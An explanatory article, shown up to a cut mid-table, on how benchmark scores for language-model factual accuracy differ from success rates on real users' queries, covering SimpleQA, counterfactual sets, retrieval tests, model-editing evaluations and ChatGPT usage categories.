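# Measuring how often language models answer real users' factual questions correctly

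## Success rates and the queries they are averaged over

Factual question answering means answering questions whose answers someone could check, such as what year a bridge opened, what the usual dose of a drug is, or when visa applications close. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, answers by generating text, using either what it learned in training or the results of a web search. The text tends to read equally well whether or not it is true. Researchers call the false or unsupported parts "hallucinations". Developers and users want to know how often a given model is right.

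A success rate is an average over a set of questions. The same model will have quite different success rates on questions about capital cities and on questions about second-division footballers of the 1950s, and both rates will be accurate.

A *query* is what a user sends to the system, together with any earlier turns of the conversation that the model sees ("and how tall is it?" can't be understood without the previous turn). The *input distribution* is how often each kind of query occurs in a stated population of users over a stated period. Students at one university in exam week have a different input distribution from the worldwide users of a search engine in 2026. For each input distribution, a model has a separate *success rate*, which is the share of queries it can be expected to answer acceptably.

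The most direct evidence about an input distribution is *production traffic*, the queries and answers of a system in actual use. Most published rates come instead from a *curated set*, a fixed list of questions that researchers chose for difficulty, clarity or ease of checking. One well-known curated set, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and most had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. GPT-4o scored below 40% on this set, but that is not evidence that ChatGPT was getting most of its users' questions wrong. A *counterfactual set* is a curated set in which researchers have altered facts, contexts or wordings to see how the answer changes.

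The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. SimpleQA uses a ChatGPT model that compares each answer with a key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last mark covers *abstention*, a reply in which the model gives no specific answer, for example by admitting that it does not know. Two models with similar success rates can have very different error rates if one abstains more often. In a comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

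### The rate as a formula

Write $x$ for a query, $P$ for the input distribution and $y$ for the model's answer, which can differ from one run to the next because models generate text with an element of chance. The grader's score $s(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The success rate of a model $M$ is then

$$R_P(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,].$$

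The success rate is the model's long-run average score when queries are sampled as often as users send them and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. A query that the model answers correctly in seven runs out of ten contributes 0.7 multiplied by that query's share of all queries.

A benchmark score is the same expression with another distribution, $Q$, in place of $P$. For a fixed list of $n$ questions, $Q$ gives each question a weight of $1/n$, regardless of how many people would ask it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make this explicit by writing a benchmark score as an average over the difficulties of its own questions, alongside a target score that uses the mix of difficulties in the intended application.

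Error bars do not account for the difference between $Q$ and $P$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions, and splits the score on each into the model's average on that question plus a random part with mean zero. The mean over $n$ questions then estimates the population mean, and its standard error shrinks as $n$ grows. For SimpleQA, the population is most naturally read as all the questions that the same trainers might have written under the same rules. A narrow error bar therefore means that OpenAI has estimated the SimpleQA rate precisely, but it doesn't show how close that rate is to the rate on any group of users' questions.

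Even when the queries are real, the way they were selected can make error rates unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns readers not to take the resulting error rates for the rates in production.

A headline percentage also leaves out two other parts of the formula, the model $M$ with all its settings and the grader behind $s$. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size is about as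 large as the hallucination rate itself. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, gave Forlini a similar explanation and added the grader as another source of variation. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not even state the number of test items.

### How a ranking can reverse

It is often easier to work with categories of query than with single queries. If category $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of what users send, and the model's success rate within the category is $r_k$, then

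$$R_P(M)=\sum_k p_k\,r_k(M).$$

Suppose two hypothetical models answer questions that are either common or obscure. Obscure questions make up 90% of the test set, because its makers wanted it to be hard, but only 10% of the questions users ask.

| Invented model | Common questions | Obscure questions | Test set (90% obscure) | In use (90% common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 45.8% | 92.2% |
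| B | 94% | 70% | 72.4% | 91.6% |

Model A's test score is $0.1\times 98+0.9\times 40=45.8$, and its rate in use is $0.9\times 98+0.1\times 40=92.2$. B scores 26.6 points higher than A on the test but 0.6 points lower in use, even though neither model changes between the last two columns.

The reversal is also delicate. The two models draw level when obscure questions make up $4/34$ of the total, or about 11.8%. At 10% A is ahead; at 12% B is. So it would not help much to know that users ask "mostly common" questions: to rank these two models, one needs the share to within a couple of points. (One might also reasonably decide that 0.6 points is too little to care about, and choose on the cost of the errors instead.)

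Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the size of this distortion. If every question is placed on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, the difference between two models on the benchmark can depart from their difference in use by at most $L\times W$. $L$ is the steepest rate at which the difference between the models changes along the scale. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of questions one would have to move, times how far, to turn the benchmark's difficulty distribution into the users'. In the invented example, with common questions at 0 and obscure ones at 1, B's lead runs from −4 to +30 points, so $L$ is 34. Eight questions in ten have to move the full length of the scale, so $W$ is 0.8. The product is 27.2 points, which equals the change in B's lead between the two right-hand columns. The bound rules out a reversal only when the difference in use is larger than $L\times W$,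 and here that difference is only 0.6 points.

In the same paper, 10 of 25 popular benchmarks lay at a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread of difficulty. The paper uses an even spread only as a neutral default because it lacks usage data. The result is therefore evidence of strong implicit weighting, but it does not measure how far the benchmarks are from the questions real users ask.

Real models also do better on common subjects than obscure ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tests long answers about entities of varying popularity, and GPT-5's factuality scores were between 0.74 and 0.88 for popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 for rare ones. Model rankings also vary by category of prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that models' win rates in some categories differ dramatically from their overall ranking, though those win rates measure which response users preferred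 rather than which was correct.

Benchmarks can also be easier than real use, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works through one such case. It treats the gaps in a model's knowledge as stretches of unequal width, with the model less reliable in the wide ones. The benchmark counts every gap equally, but users land in gaps in proportion to their width. The average uncertainty that users meet is therefore larger than the benchmark average by a factor of $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. In the paper's baseline CV equals 1, so users meet twice the benchmark's average uncertainty. The paper proposes correcting for this with the category formula above, weighting each domain's score by its share of use.

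OpenAI has published figures for comparing real models on both kinds of question. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for seven models and describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows the error rates on that test for four of the seven.

| Model | SimpleQA, no web access: correct answers | ChatGPT-like prompts, browsing on: responses with a major error |
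|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 54% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 20.6% |

o3 scores eight points higher than gpt-5-main on SimpleQA, but it makes major errors in nearly twice as many responses to the ChatGPT-like prompts. A larger share of o3's claims are also incorrect (12.7% against 9.6%), so longer answers don't fully explain the difference. gpt-5-thinking differs from o3 by only one point on SimpleQA, yet its rate of major errors on the ChatGPT-like prompts is less than a quarter of o3's.

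This looks just like the invented example but may have a different cause. The two columns differ in their queries, web access, answer length and grading method. No choice of category shares would turn one column into the other.

### A changed mix and changed conditions

A model's success rate can therefore differ between a test and real use for two reasons. The mix of question categories may differ, even if the model does equally well within each category in both settings. Or the model may do better or worse within the same category, because real users phrase things differently or the system around the model has changed. Reweighting the test's category success rates to match the mix in real use corrects only for the first.

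Demographers met the same problem when comparing death rates between populations of different ages. Evelyn Kitagawa published a solution in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) restate in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. Let $p_k$ and $r_k$ be the category shares and success rates in use, and $q_k$ and $t_k$ the same quantities on the test. Then

$$R_P-R_Q=\sum_k \frac{r_k+t_k}{2}\,(p_k-q_k)\;+\;\sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(r_k-t_k).$$

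The first sum is the part of the gap due to the different mix of queries, and the second is the part due to different success rates within categories.

In the table of invented models the second sum is zero. Suppose now, still inventing, that users write short and misspelt questions, so that in use model A gets only 93% of common questions right and 30% of obscure ones. Its rate in use is 86.7%. The rise from 45.8% is 40.9 points, which the formula splits into +48.4 for the easier mix and −7.5 for the worse conditions. Model A does worse in use on both kinds of question, and its overall rate still nearly doubles. An evaluator who took the test results and reweighted them to the users' mix would have forecast 92.2%, which is 5.5 points too high. (The error is 5.5 and not 7.5 because the forecast uses the users' own shares, while Kitagawa's split uses the average of the two sets of shares.)

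Reweighting thus assumes that $r_k=t_k$ in every category. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, develop the same distinction for prediction models in general. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a person has a job, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds for whom the model was already less accurate, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data can help. Or people with the same characteristics may be employed at different rates in the two states, in which case someone may have to collect new data in Maryland. Cai and colleagues also note that performance can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places. This matters just as much for chatbots, because if users send a kind of query that the test lacks, there is no $t_k$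 to reweight.

Kaur (2026) describes the extreme case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Her argument concerns harmful outputs, but it also applies to wrong answers. If a model fails only on queries that are extremely rare under $Q$ but make up almost all of $P$, it will pass the test and still give wrong answers to nearly all users' queries. Without an assumption linking the two distributions, a result on $Q$ puts no bound on the rate under $P$.

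Both causes appear together in a study of MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers students' administrative questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested its search component on 1,851 questions that a Google tool had generated from the faculty's documents, and on real questions from a survey of students. They counted a search as successful if the right page was among the first five results, so the success rate is for retrieval, not final answers. It was 82% to 90% on the generated questions, depending on the configuration, and 53% to 55% on the students' questions.

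The students asked a different mix of questions from the generated set. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of their questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, and another 7.5% of their questions were about the academic calendar, which the generated set didn't cover. But retrieval was also worse on the students' questions within six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared, so reweighting the generated set to match the students' mix would probably still have left the forecast too high. The students' questions were also shorter, averaging 6.8 words (one was just "Timetable?"), while the generated questions averaged 15.7.

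The configuration that led on the generated questions, by about five points over the next best, lost its lead on the students' real questions. The score on the real questions covers only the 165 of 322 that had a page to find, and many of the other 157 needed live or personal information. The configurations differed by about three questions, which is too few to show that the ranking reversed. A bigger problem is that returning the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, level with the best configuration.

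To estimate $R_P$, an evaluator defines the users, the period and what counts as success, then collects real queries and samples from them. The evaluator reproduces the system as users encounter it, grades its answers, varies the wording of the queries and repeats the runs. After release, the evaluator checks the forecast against production traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies much of this procedure to unwanted behaviour by giving a new model the openings of recorded conversations and auditing its next response. The paper describes public chat datasets as a useful starting point when private logs are unavailable, but not as a substitute for representative traffic.

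## What curated and counterfactual question sets measure

That procedure requires real queries and a lot of grading, and many questions about a model can be answered without it. A developer who wants to know whether an update made a model forget obscure dates can ask for the same list of dates before and after the update, even if no user would ever ask for them. That becomes a problem if the developer uses the result to tell customers how often the model is wrong. The conclusions a score can support depend largely on how the questions were chosen, and question sets differ widely in this respect.

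### How OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Paid "AI trainers" wrote the questions and answers and gave a web page to support each answer. Each question had to be worded so that it had only one correct answer. Trainers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. They had to ask which city or which company instead.

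The trainer then read the answers of four OpenAI models. If none was wrong, the trainer had to drop the question and write another. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed slightly easier questions and made the set more useful for comparing small models. A second trainer answered each remaining question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed.

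As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the answer key on 56. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the 56 to real faults in the data, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other, and estimated the set's error rate at about 3%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong labels, redundant questions and a lopsided choice of topics in the set. They produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that they describe as more reliable and more challenging.

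The low scores come mainly from the rule that at least one of the four models must answer each question wrong. In an invented example, 80% of the trainers' drafts are easy questions, which each model gets right 95% of the time, and 20% are hard ones, which each gets right 30% of the time. A model would score 82% on all the drafts. If the four models' answers are independent, an easy question passes the screening with probability $1-0.95^4\approx 0.19$ and a hard one with probability $1-0.3^4\approx 0.99$. Hard questions therefore make up 57% of the final set, and the same model scores 58% on it.

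A reader can't calculate the 82% from the 58% without the discarded drafts. Even the 82% would be a rate on questions written by trainers rather than users. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates.

The screening may also favor some developers' models over others. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used in the screening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Among the questions each attempted, Claude was right on 44.5% and GPT-4o on 38.0%. Some of that lead may exist because the trainers discarded questions that the GPT-4 models could answer but had no reason to discard those that only Claude could answer.

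### False contexts and changed questions

Counterfactual sets usually select questions in the opposite way, keeping only facts the model already gets right. Researchers start with a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple", and check that the model completes "iPhone was developed by" correctly. They then replace the object with a false one of the same kind, such as "Google", put the false sentence in front of the prompt, and ask again. If the model now answers "Google", it has used the context, whereas if it still answers "Apple", it has used what it learned in training, which researchers call its memory.

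Many of these tests use false facts from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) originally built it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test ROME, their method for rewriting a single fact in a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). They wanted statements that the model would not already rate as probable. After inserting "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", for example, they could check whether the model rated medicine as more probable than physics, whether it still did so under other wordings, and whether the edit had left facts about other physicists unchanged. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on the first check, 96.4% on the second and 75.4% on the third.

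Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, turned CounterFact into the context test described above. They kept 10,000 cases that the model completed correctly on its own, then added the false sentence, preceded by the word "Redefine". GPT-2 small rated the false object above the true one in 96% of these cases. Its accuracy on these facts is therefore 100% without the false sentence and at most 4% with it, and neither number measures how often GPT-2 is right in general.

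Ortu and colleagues needed facts the model knew because they wanted to trace which parts of the network favour the context and which favour memory. Their results don't carry over to every model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. But in the newer Llama 3.1 8B they found much less specialisation among the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

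A one-sentence falsehood is also crude evidence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a more natural set, which others call ConflictQA, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked a model a question and had it write out the background to its answer. They then changed the answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting the new one. In their example, which asks for Google DeepMind's chief scientist, the answer changed from Demis Hassabis to Jeff Dean. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own background passage and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since the original belief can't have been firm.

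When Xie and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage the model had written, the models mostly kept their original answers. This is perhaps not surprising, since the swaps produced evidence like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". When the models read two fluent passages that contradicted their original answer, GPT-4 kept that answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the one the passages supported, and ChatGPT in 3.7%. With one passage supporting each answer, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%. The same model can therefore appear to resist contrary evidence or accept it too readily, depending on how the evidence is written.

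It isn't clear whether a model should follow a passage that conflicts with its original answer or stick to that answer. Xie and colleagues also kept questions that the model had originally got wrong, so the conflicting passage is sometimes the true one. A model that always followed the context would do well or badly depending on whether its search tool returned corrections or spam.

Contrast sets avoid this difficulty because every version of the question has a right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) changed existing test items just enough to make a different answer correct. For example, one item says that an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. A model counts as consistent on an item only if it gets every version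 right, including the original.

On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, a strong model of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the changed ones, and was consistent on 39% of the sets. The researchers tested themselves on four of their ten datasets and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the changed questions, so harder questions don't explain most of the models' difficulty. Those models are long out of date, but the design rule still matters. Gardner and colleagues wrote the changed questions without using a model, because choosing questions that one model fails would tailor the set to that model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI did use model failures to choose questions for SimpleQA.

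### The same tests on retrieved evidence

Many deployed systems search for relevant text and place it in the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) tested whether findings from CounterFact and ConflictQA hold for text retrieved by real searches.

Researchers built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence, from 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had assessed. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing, used a ranking model to pick the most relevant passages, and added the fact-checkers' own summaries. Paid annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled. About half of the retrieved passages took no clear stance or gave too little evidence to settle the claim. In the two synthetic sets,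 the evidence always settles the claim because it was created to do so.

To compare the three, Hagström and colleagues recast the synthetic items as claims with evidence. Two models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, judged each claim "True", "False" or "None", first without the evidence and then with it. Let $p_t$ and $p'_t$ be the probabilities that a model gives to reply $t$ before and after seeing the evidence. The change, scaled by how far the probability could have moved, is

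$$\Delta_t=\begin{cases}(p'_t-p_t)/(1-p_t) & \text{if } p'_t\ge p_t,\\ (p'_t-p_t)/p_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The measure of context use, ACU, is the average of $d_t\,\Delta_t$ over the three replies, where $d_t$ is $+1$ for the reply that fits the evidence and $-1$ for the other two. In an invented example, a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability of "False" rises from 0.30 to 0.65, while "True" falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and "None" from 0.20 to 0.10. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in the right direction, so ACU is 0.5. A negative value means that the evidence moved the model away from the reply that fits it, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

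On the synthetic sets, both models used supporting evidence far more than refuting evidence, which often repelled them. On DRUID, repulsion was rare, and supporting evidence was less influential and refuting evidence more influential than on the synthetic sets. In ConflictQA, supporting passages that shared more words with the claim had more influence, but on DRUID word overlap predicted very little.

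Some findings did hold on both ConflictQA and DRUID. References to outside sources made little difference, and Llama was less faithful to long refuting passages.

Conflicts between evidence and memory were less common in DRUID than in CounterFact or ConflictQA, but they still occurred. For Llama, 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact contradicted the model's verdict, as did 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The paper's introduction describes such conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which seems too strong given the 58% rate in DRUID.

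DRUID uses real evidence, but Hagström and colleagues chose its mix of claims, spreading them as evenly as they could over seven fact-checking sources and over true, half-true and false verdicts. People don't ask chatbots about true and false rumours equally often, so DRUID is better evidence of how models handle retrieved text than of how often they answer users correctly.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 models and seven techniques for making a model use relevant text or ignore irrelevant text. It used CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions, a question-answering set with passages from Wikipedia. A model scored 1 on an item if it gave the answer supported by a relevant passage or kept its original answer when the passage was irrelevant.

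Three of the techniques brought every model that wasn't already perfect to a score near 1 on CounterFact's conflicting passages, but they brought no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID. Averaged over all kinds of passage, the techniques' gains on those two sets were close to zero, because a technique that helped with relevant passages tended to hurt with irrelevant ones.

Larger models generally did better on Natural Questions and DRUID but worse on CounterFact, so anyone who picked a model by its CounterFact score would tend to pick a small one. Hagström and colleagues suggest that a single bare sentence is not enough to override facts a large model has strongly memorized.

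CUB's realistic sets also have weaknesses. The researchers created the conflicts in Natural Questions artificially, by substituting another answer into the passage. Only 0.4% of the 4,302 DRUID test items have irrelevant passages, so the scores for irrelevant passages are based on about 17 items.

### Model editing under ordinary test conditions

In the comparisons so far, the questions and the evidence changed together. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the questions fixed and changed how they ran the test. They studied model editing, the family of methods that includes ROME. Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 96% for these methods.

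Yang and colleagues assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing sets, including SimpleQA. They took questions that a model had answered wrong, edited the right answers into the model, and asked again the way question-answering tests normally do. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions. Averaged over three models, success on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual editing test and 38.9% under ordinary question-answering conditions. Kitagawa's split would put the whole drop in its second sum, because the mix of questions is identical.

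The usual editing test differs from ordinary use in four ways. It asks the question in the same bare form that the edit used, with no added instructions. It uses teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds in the correct answer so far after each word instead of the model's own output, so one wrong word doesn't affect the rest. It cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, and it gives partial credit for matching words.

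Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on 3,000 of the questions with Llama-3-8b. Arranged so that each row removes one more shortcut, their results for four of the methods are:

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Teacher forcing also removed | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
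| Another model also judges correctness | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer also runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Scores for FT-M, ROME and WISE fall most when the model is allowed to finish its answer instead of being cut off at the length of the correct one. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first two words alone would count as correct. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and the length cut, because both use the correct answer, which nobody has in real use. For GRACE, however, adding instructions lowered the score most.

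The measured effect of each shortcut depends on the order in which the shortcuts are removed. Letting ROME's answers run on lowered its score by 48 points without the added instructions and by 23 points with them.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, which is closer to how a company would have to use these methods. Averaged over three models, FT-M succeeded 40.5% of the time and the other methods about 3%.

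### Two error rates for gpt-5-thinking

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives two very different error rates for gpt-5-thinking. On SimpleQA without web access, the model answered 40% of the questions wrongly and did not attempt about 5%. On the ChatGPT-like prompts with browsing on, OpenAI's chart shows that 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error.

The two tests differ in much more than their questions:

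| | SimpleQA figure | Production-style figures |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Trainers, who screened them against earlier OpenAI models | Prompts representative of real conversations |
| Subject matter | Facts that don't change, each with one answer | Whatever users bring, including current and open-ended matters |
| Web access | None | Browsing on |
| Form of answer | One short fact | A response with about seven correct claims on average |
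| Denominator | All questions | All claims, or all responses |
| What counts as an error | Any contradiction of the key | Any wrong claim, or at least one major wrong claim |
| Grader | A model with an answer key | A model with web access and no key, which OpenAI checked against human judgements |

The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per claim or per response. With 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of claims wrong, a response contains about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI's 4.8% is much lower, partly because it excludes minor errors and perhaps because errors cluster in a few responses.

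The model also has more choice about which facts to state in a long answer. Each SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, while a user who asks about a composer may be satisfied with seven easy claims out of the hundreds the model could have made.

Web access changes what SimpleQA tests. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions, so a model that can browse often needs only to find the right page. (The study of Google's AI Overviews that used SimpleQA questions tested a system with search.)

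To separate the effect of the questions from that of browsing, OpenAI would have to run both kinds of question with and without the web, using one grader and one definition of error. Here are some invented results:

| Invented error rates | No web access | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions | 40% | 8% |
| Users' questions | 12% | 5% |

If we turn on browsing first and then change the questions, browsing accounts for 32 of the 35 points and the questions for 3. In the other order, the questions account for 28 and browsing for 7. So even the full experiment wouldn't give a single figure for how much of the gap is due to the questions, although it would show that either change alone removes most of the errors.

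OpenAI published one controlled comparison of this kind, running its models on open-ended prompts from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore, with browsing on and with browsing off. In both conditions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA without browsing, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong and o3 got 46%. Web access can't explain why the gap is so much wider on the open-ended prompts, since it remained with browsing off. The difference must come from the questions, the length of the answers or the grading, but these figures don't show which.

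### When a curated set is enough

Curated sets are better than logged conversations for finding out why a model fails. Xie and colleagues showed that fluency matters by putting the same false answer into a clumsy passage and a fluent one. In logged conversations, the clumsy and fluent passages would also have differed in website, subject and user, making the effect of fluency harder to isolate.

Curated question sets also make it easier to ask the same question repeatedly. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more likely to be correct. When asked to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. Both tests need many questions with known answers.

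Public question sets also let outsiders compare models and check results, although developers can train towards them. Anyone can run SimpleQA on any model and dispute the result, but outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's test on production-style prompts, so they cannot check its estimate.

Curated sets also cover cases that random sampling would miss. Gardner and colleagues tested a grammatical parser that scored 95.7% on a standard collection of sentences. When they altered sentences so that a phrase such as "with great urgency" modified a different word, the parser got both the original and the altered version right only 17.3% of the time. They doubt that an ordinary test would have exposed the problem, because any particular combination of words is rare. Dangerous queries can also be too rare to sample reliably. If one query in 10,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a random sample of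 2,000 has only an 18% chance of containing at least one, while a pharmacist could write 200 in a few days.

Failures on such a set are more informative than good scores. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has it. If a model gives dangerous answers to 60 of the pharmacist's 200 questions, the developer can start fixing the problem without waiting for usage data. But a model that gives no dangerous answers on the set may still give them when users phrase their questions in ways the pharmacist didn't think of.

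Choosing between two models sometimes needs no usage data either. By the category formula, a model that does at least as well as its rival in every category also does at least as well overall, whatever each category's share of questions. A curated set that covers every category can therefore settle the choice if the models rank the same way within each category in real use. This doesn't work for the invented models A and B, because each is better on one kind of question. An overall error rate, such as "wrong one time in twenty", always depends on the shares.

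## Deciding what to count: users, units and success

Those shares depend on whose questions the evaluator counts. "How often is ChatGPT right?" could be about free users or corporate customers, last week or last year, every message or only requests for facts. A "right" answer could have no mistakes at all, or only mistakes that don't matter. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick from a wide range of rates without falsifying anything, so it is best to write the choices down before collecting any data.

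### Product, users and period

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages into categories, without any person reading them. The messages came from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers excluded business and university accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, those who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. An error rate for this population could be quite wrong for a law firm with a business account.

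People also use the same model through different products. ChatGPT has web search on by default, but many requests through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, don't use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that, on real ChatGPT queries, 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had errors with search on and 12.0% with search off. OpenAI ran the model at its maximum reasoning effort, so neither figure is exactly the error rate for someone who uses a faster setting.

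The period matters because people change what they use chatbots for. Among the messages Chatterji and colleagues studied, requests for information rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. A chart in *What ChatGPT Users Want* shows information seeking at 21.3% for the whole study period. All these shares are now more than a year old and may no longer hold.

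### Which queries count as factual

Chatterji and colleagues separate "Seeking Information" from "Practical Guidance" by asking whether the answer should be the same for everyone. Asking for the Boston Marathon qualifying times counts as seeking information, while asking for a training plan suited to one's own fitness counts as practical guidance.

That is a sensible line for a study of usage, but it doesn't separate answers that can be false from answers that can't. The training plan might give the wrong date for the race, or the wrong recovery time for a strained tendon. Tutoring, which is full of checkable facts, counts as guidance too. The share of queries that count as factual therefore depends heavily on the definition:

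| Definition of a factual query | Share of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|
| "Seeking Information" only | 21.3% |
| The same, plus tutoring (10.2%) and how-to advice (8.5%) | 40.0% |
| Every message that asks for information or advice ("Asking") | 49% |

Even the widest definition leaves out requests such as "draft a report on our competitors". The study would class this request as "Doing", even though the report could be full of errors.

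For comparing models, it is safer to classify each query before anyone has seen an answer. Grading every response that contains a checkable claim would avoid this step, but each model's answers would then affect which queries it is graded on. If one model gives a runner specific dates and distances and another gives only general encouragement, the runner's query counts for the first model but not the second. A workable rule is to include a query if an adequate answer would have to state at least one fact that a stranger could check, and then to grade only the facts, not the advice.

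The classifier also needs the earlier turns, and Chatterji and colleagues give it up to ten previous messages.

### Equal weight for queries, users or harm

Suppose that user $u$ sends $n_u$ queries and gets acceptable answers to a share $r_u$ of them. With $N$ users in all, an evaluator can average over queries or over users:

$$R_{\text{query}}=\frac{\sum_u n_u r_u}{\sum_u n_u},\qquad R_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u r_u,\qquad R_{\text{query}}-R_{\text{user}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_u,r_u)}{\bar n}.$$

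Here $\bar n$ is the average number of queries per user. The covariance is positive if people who send more queries tend to get better answers, and zero if there is no such tendency. In this invented month, it is large:

| Invented group | Users | Queries per user | Share of all queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 400 | 67.8% | 97% |
| Light users | 950 | 10 | 32.2% | 85% |

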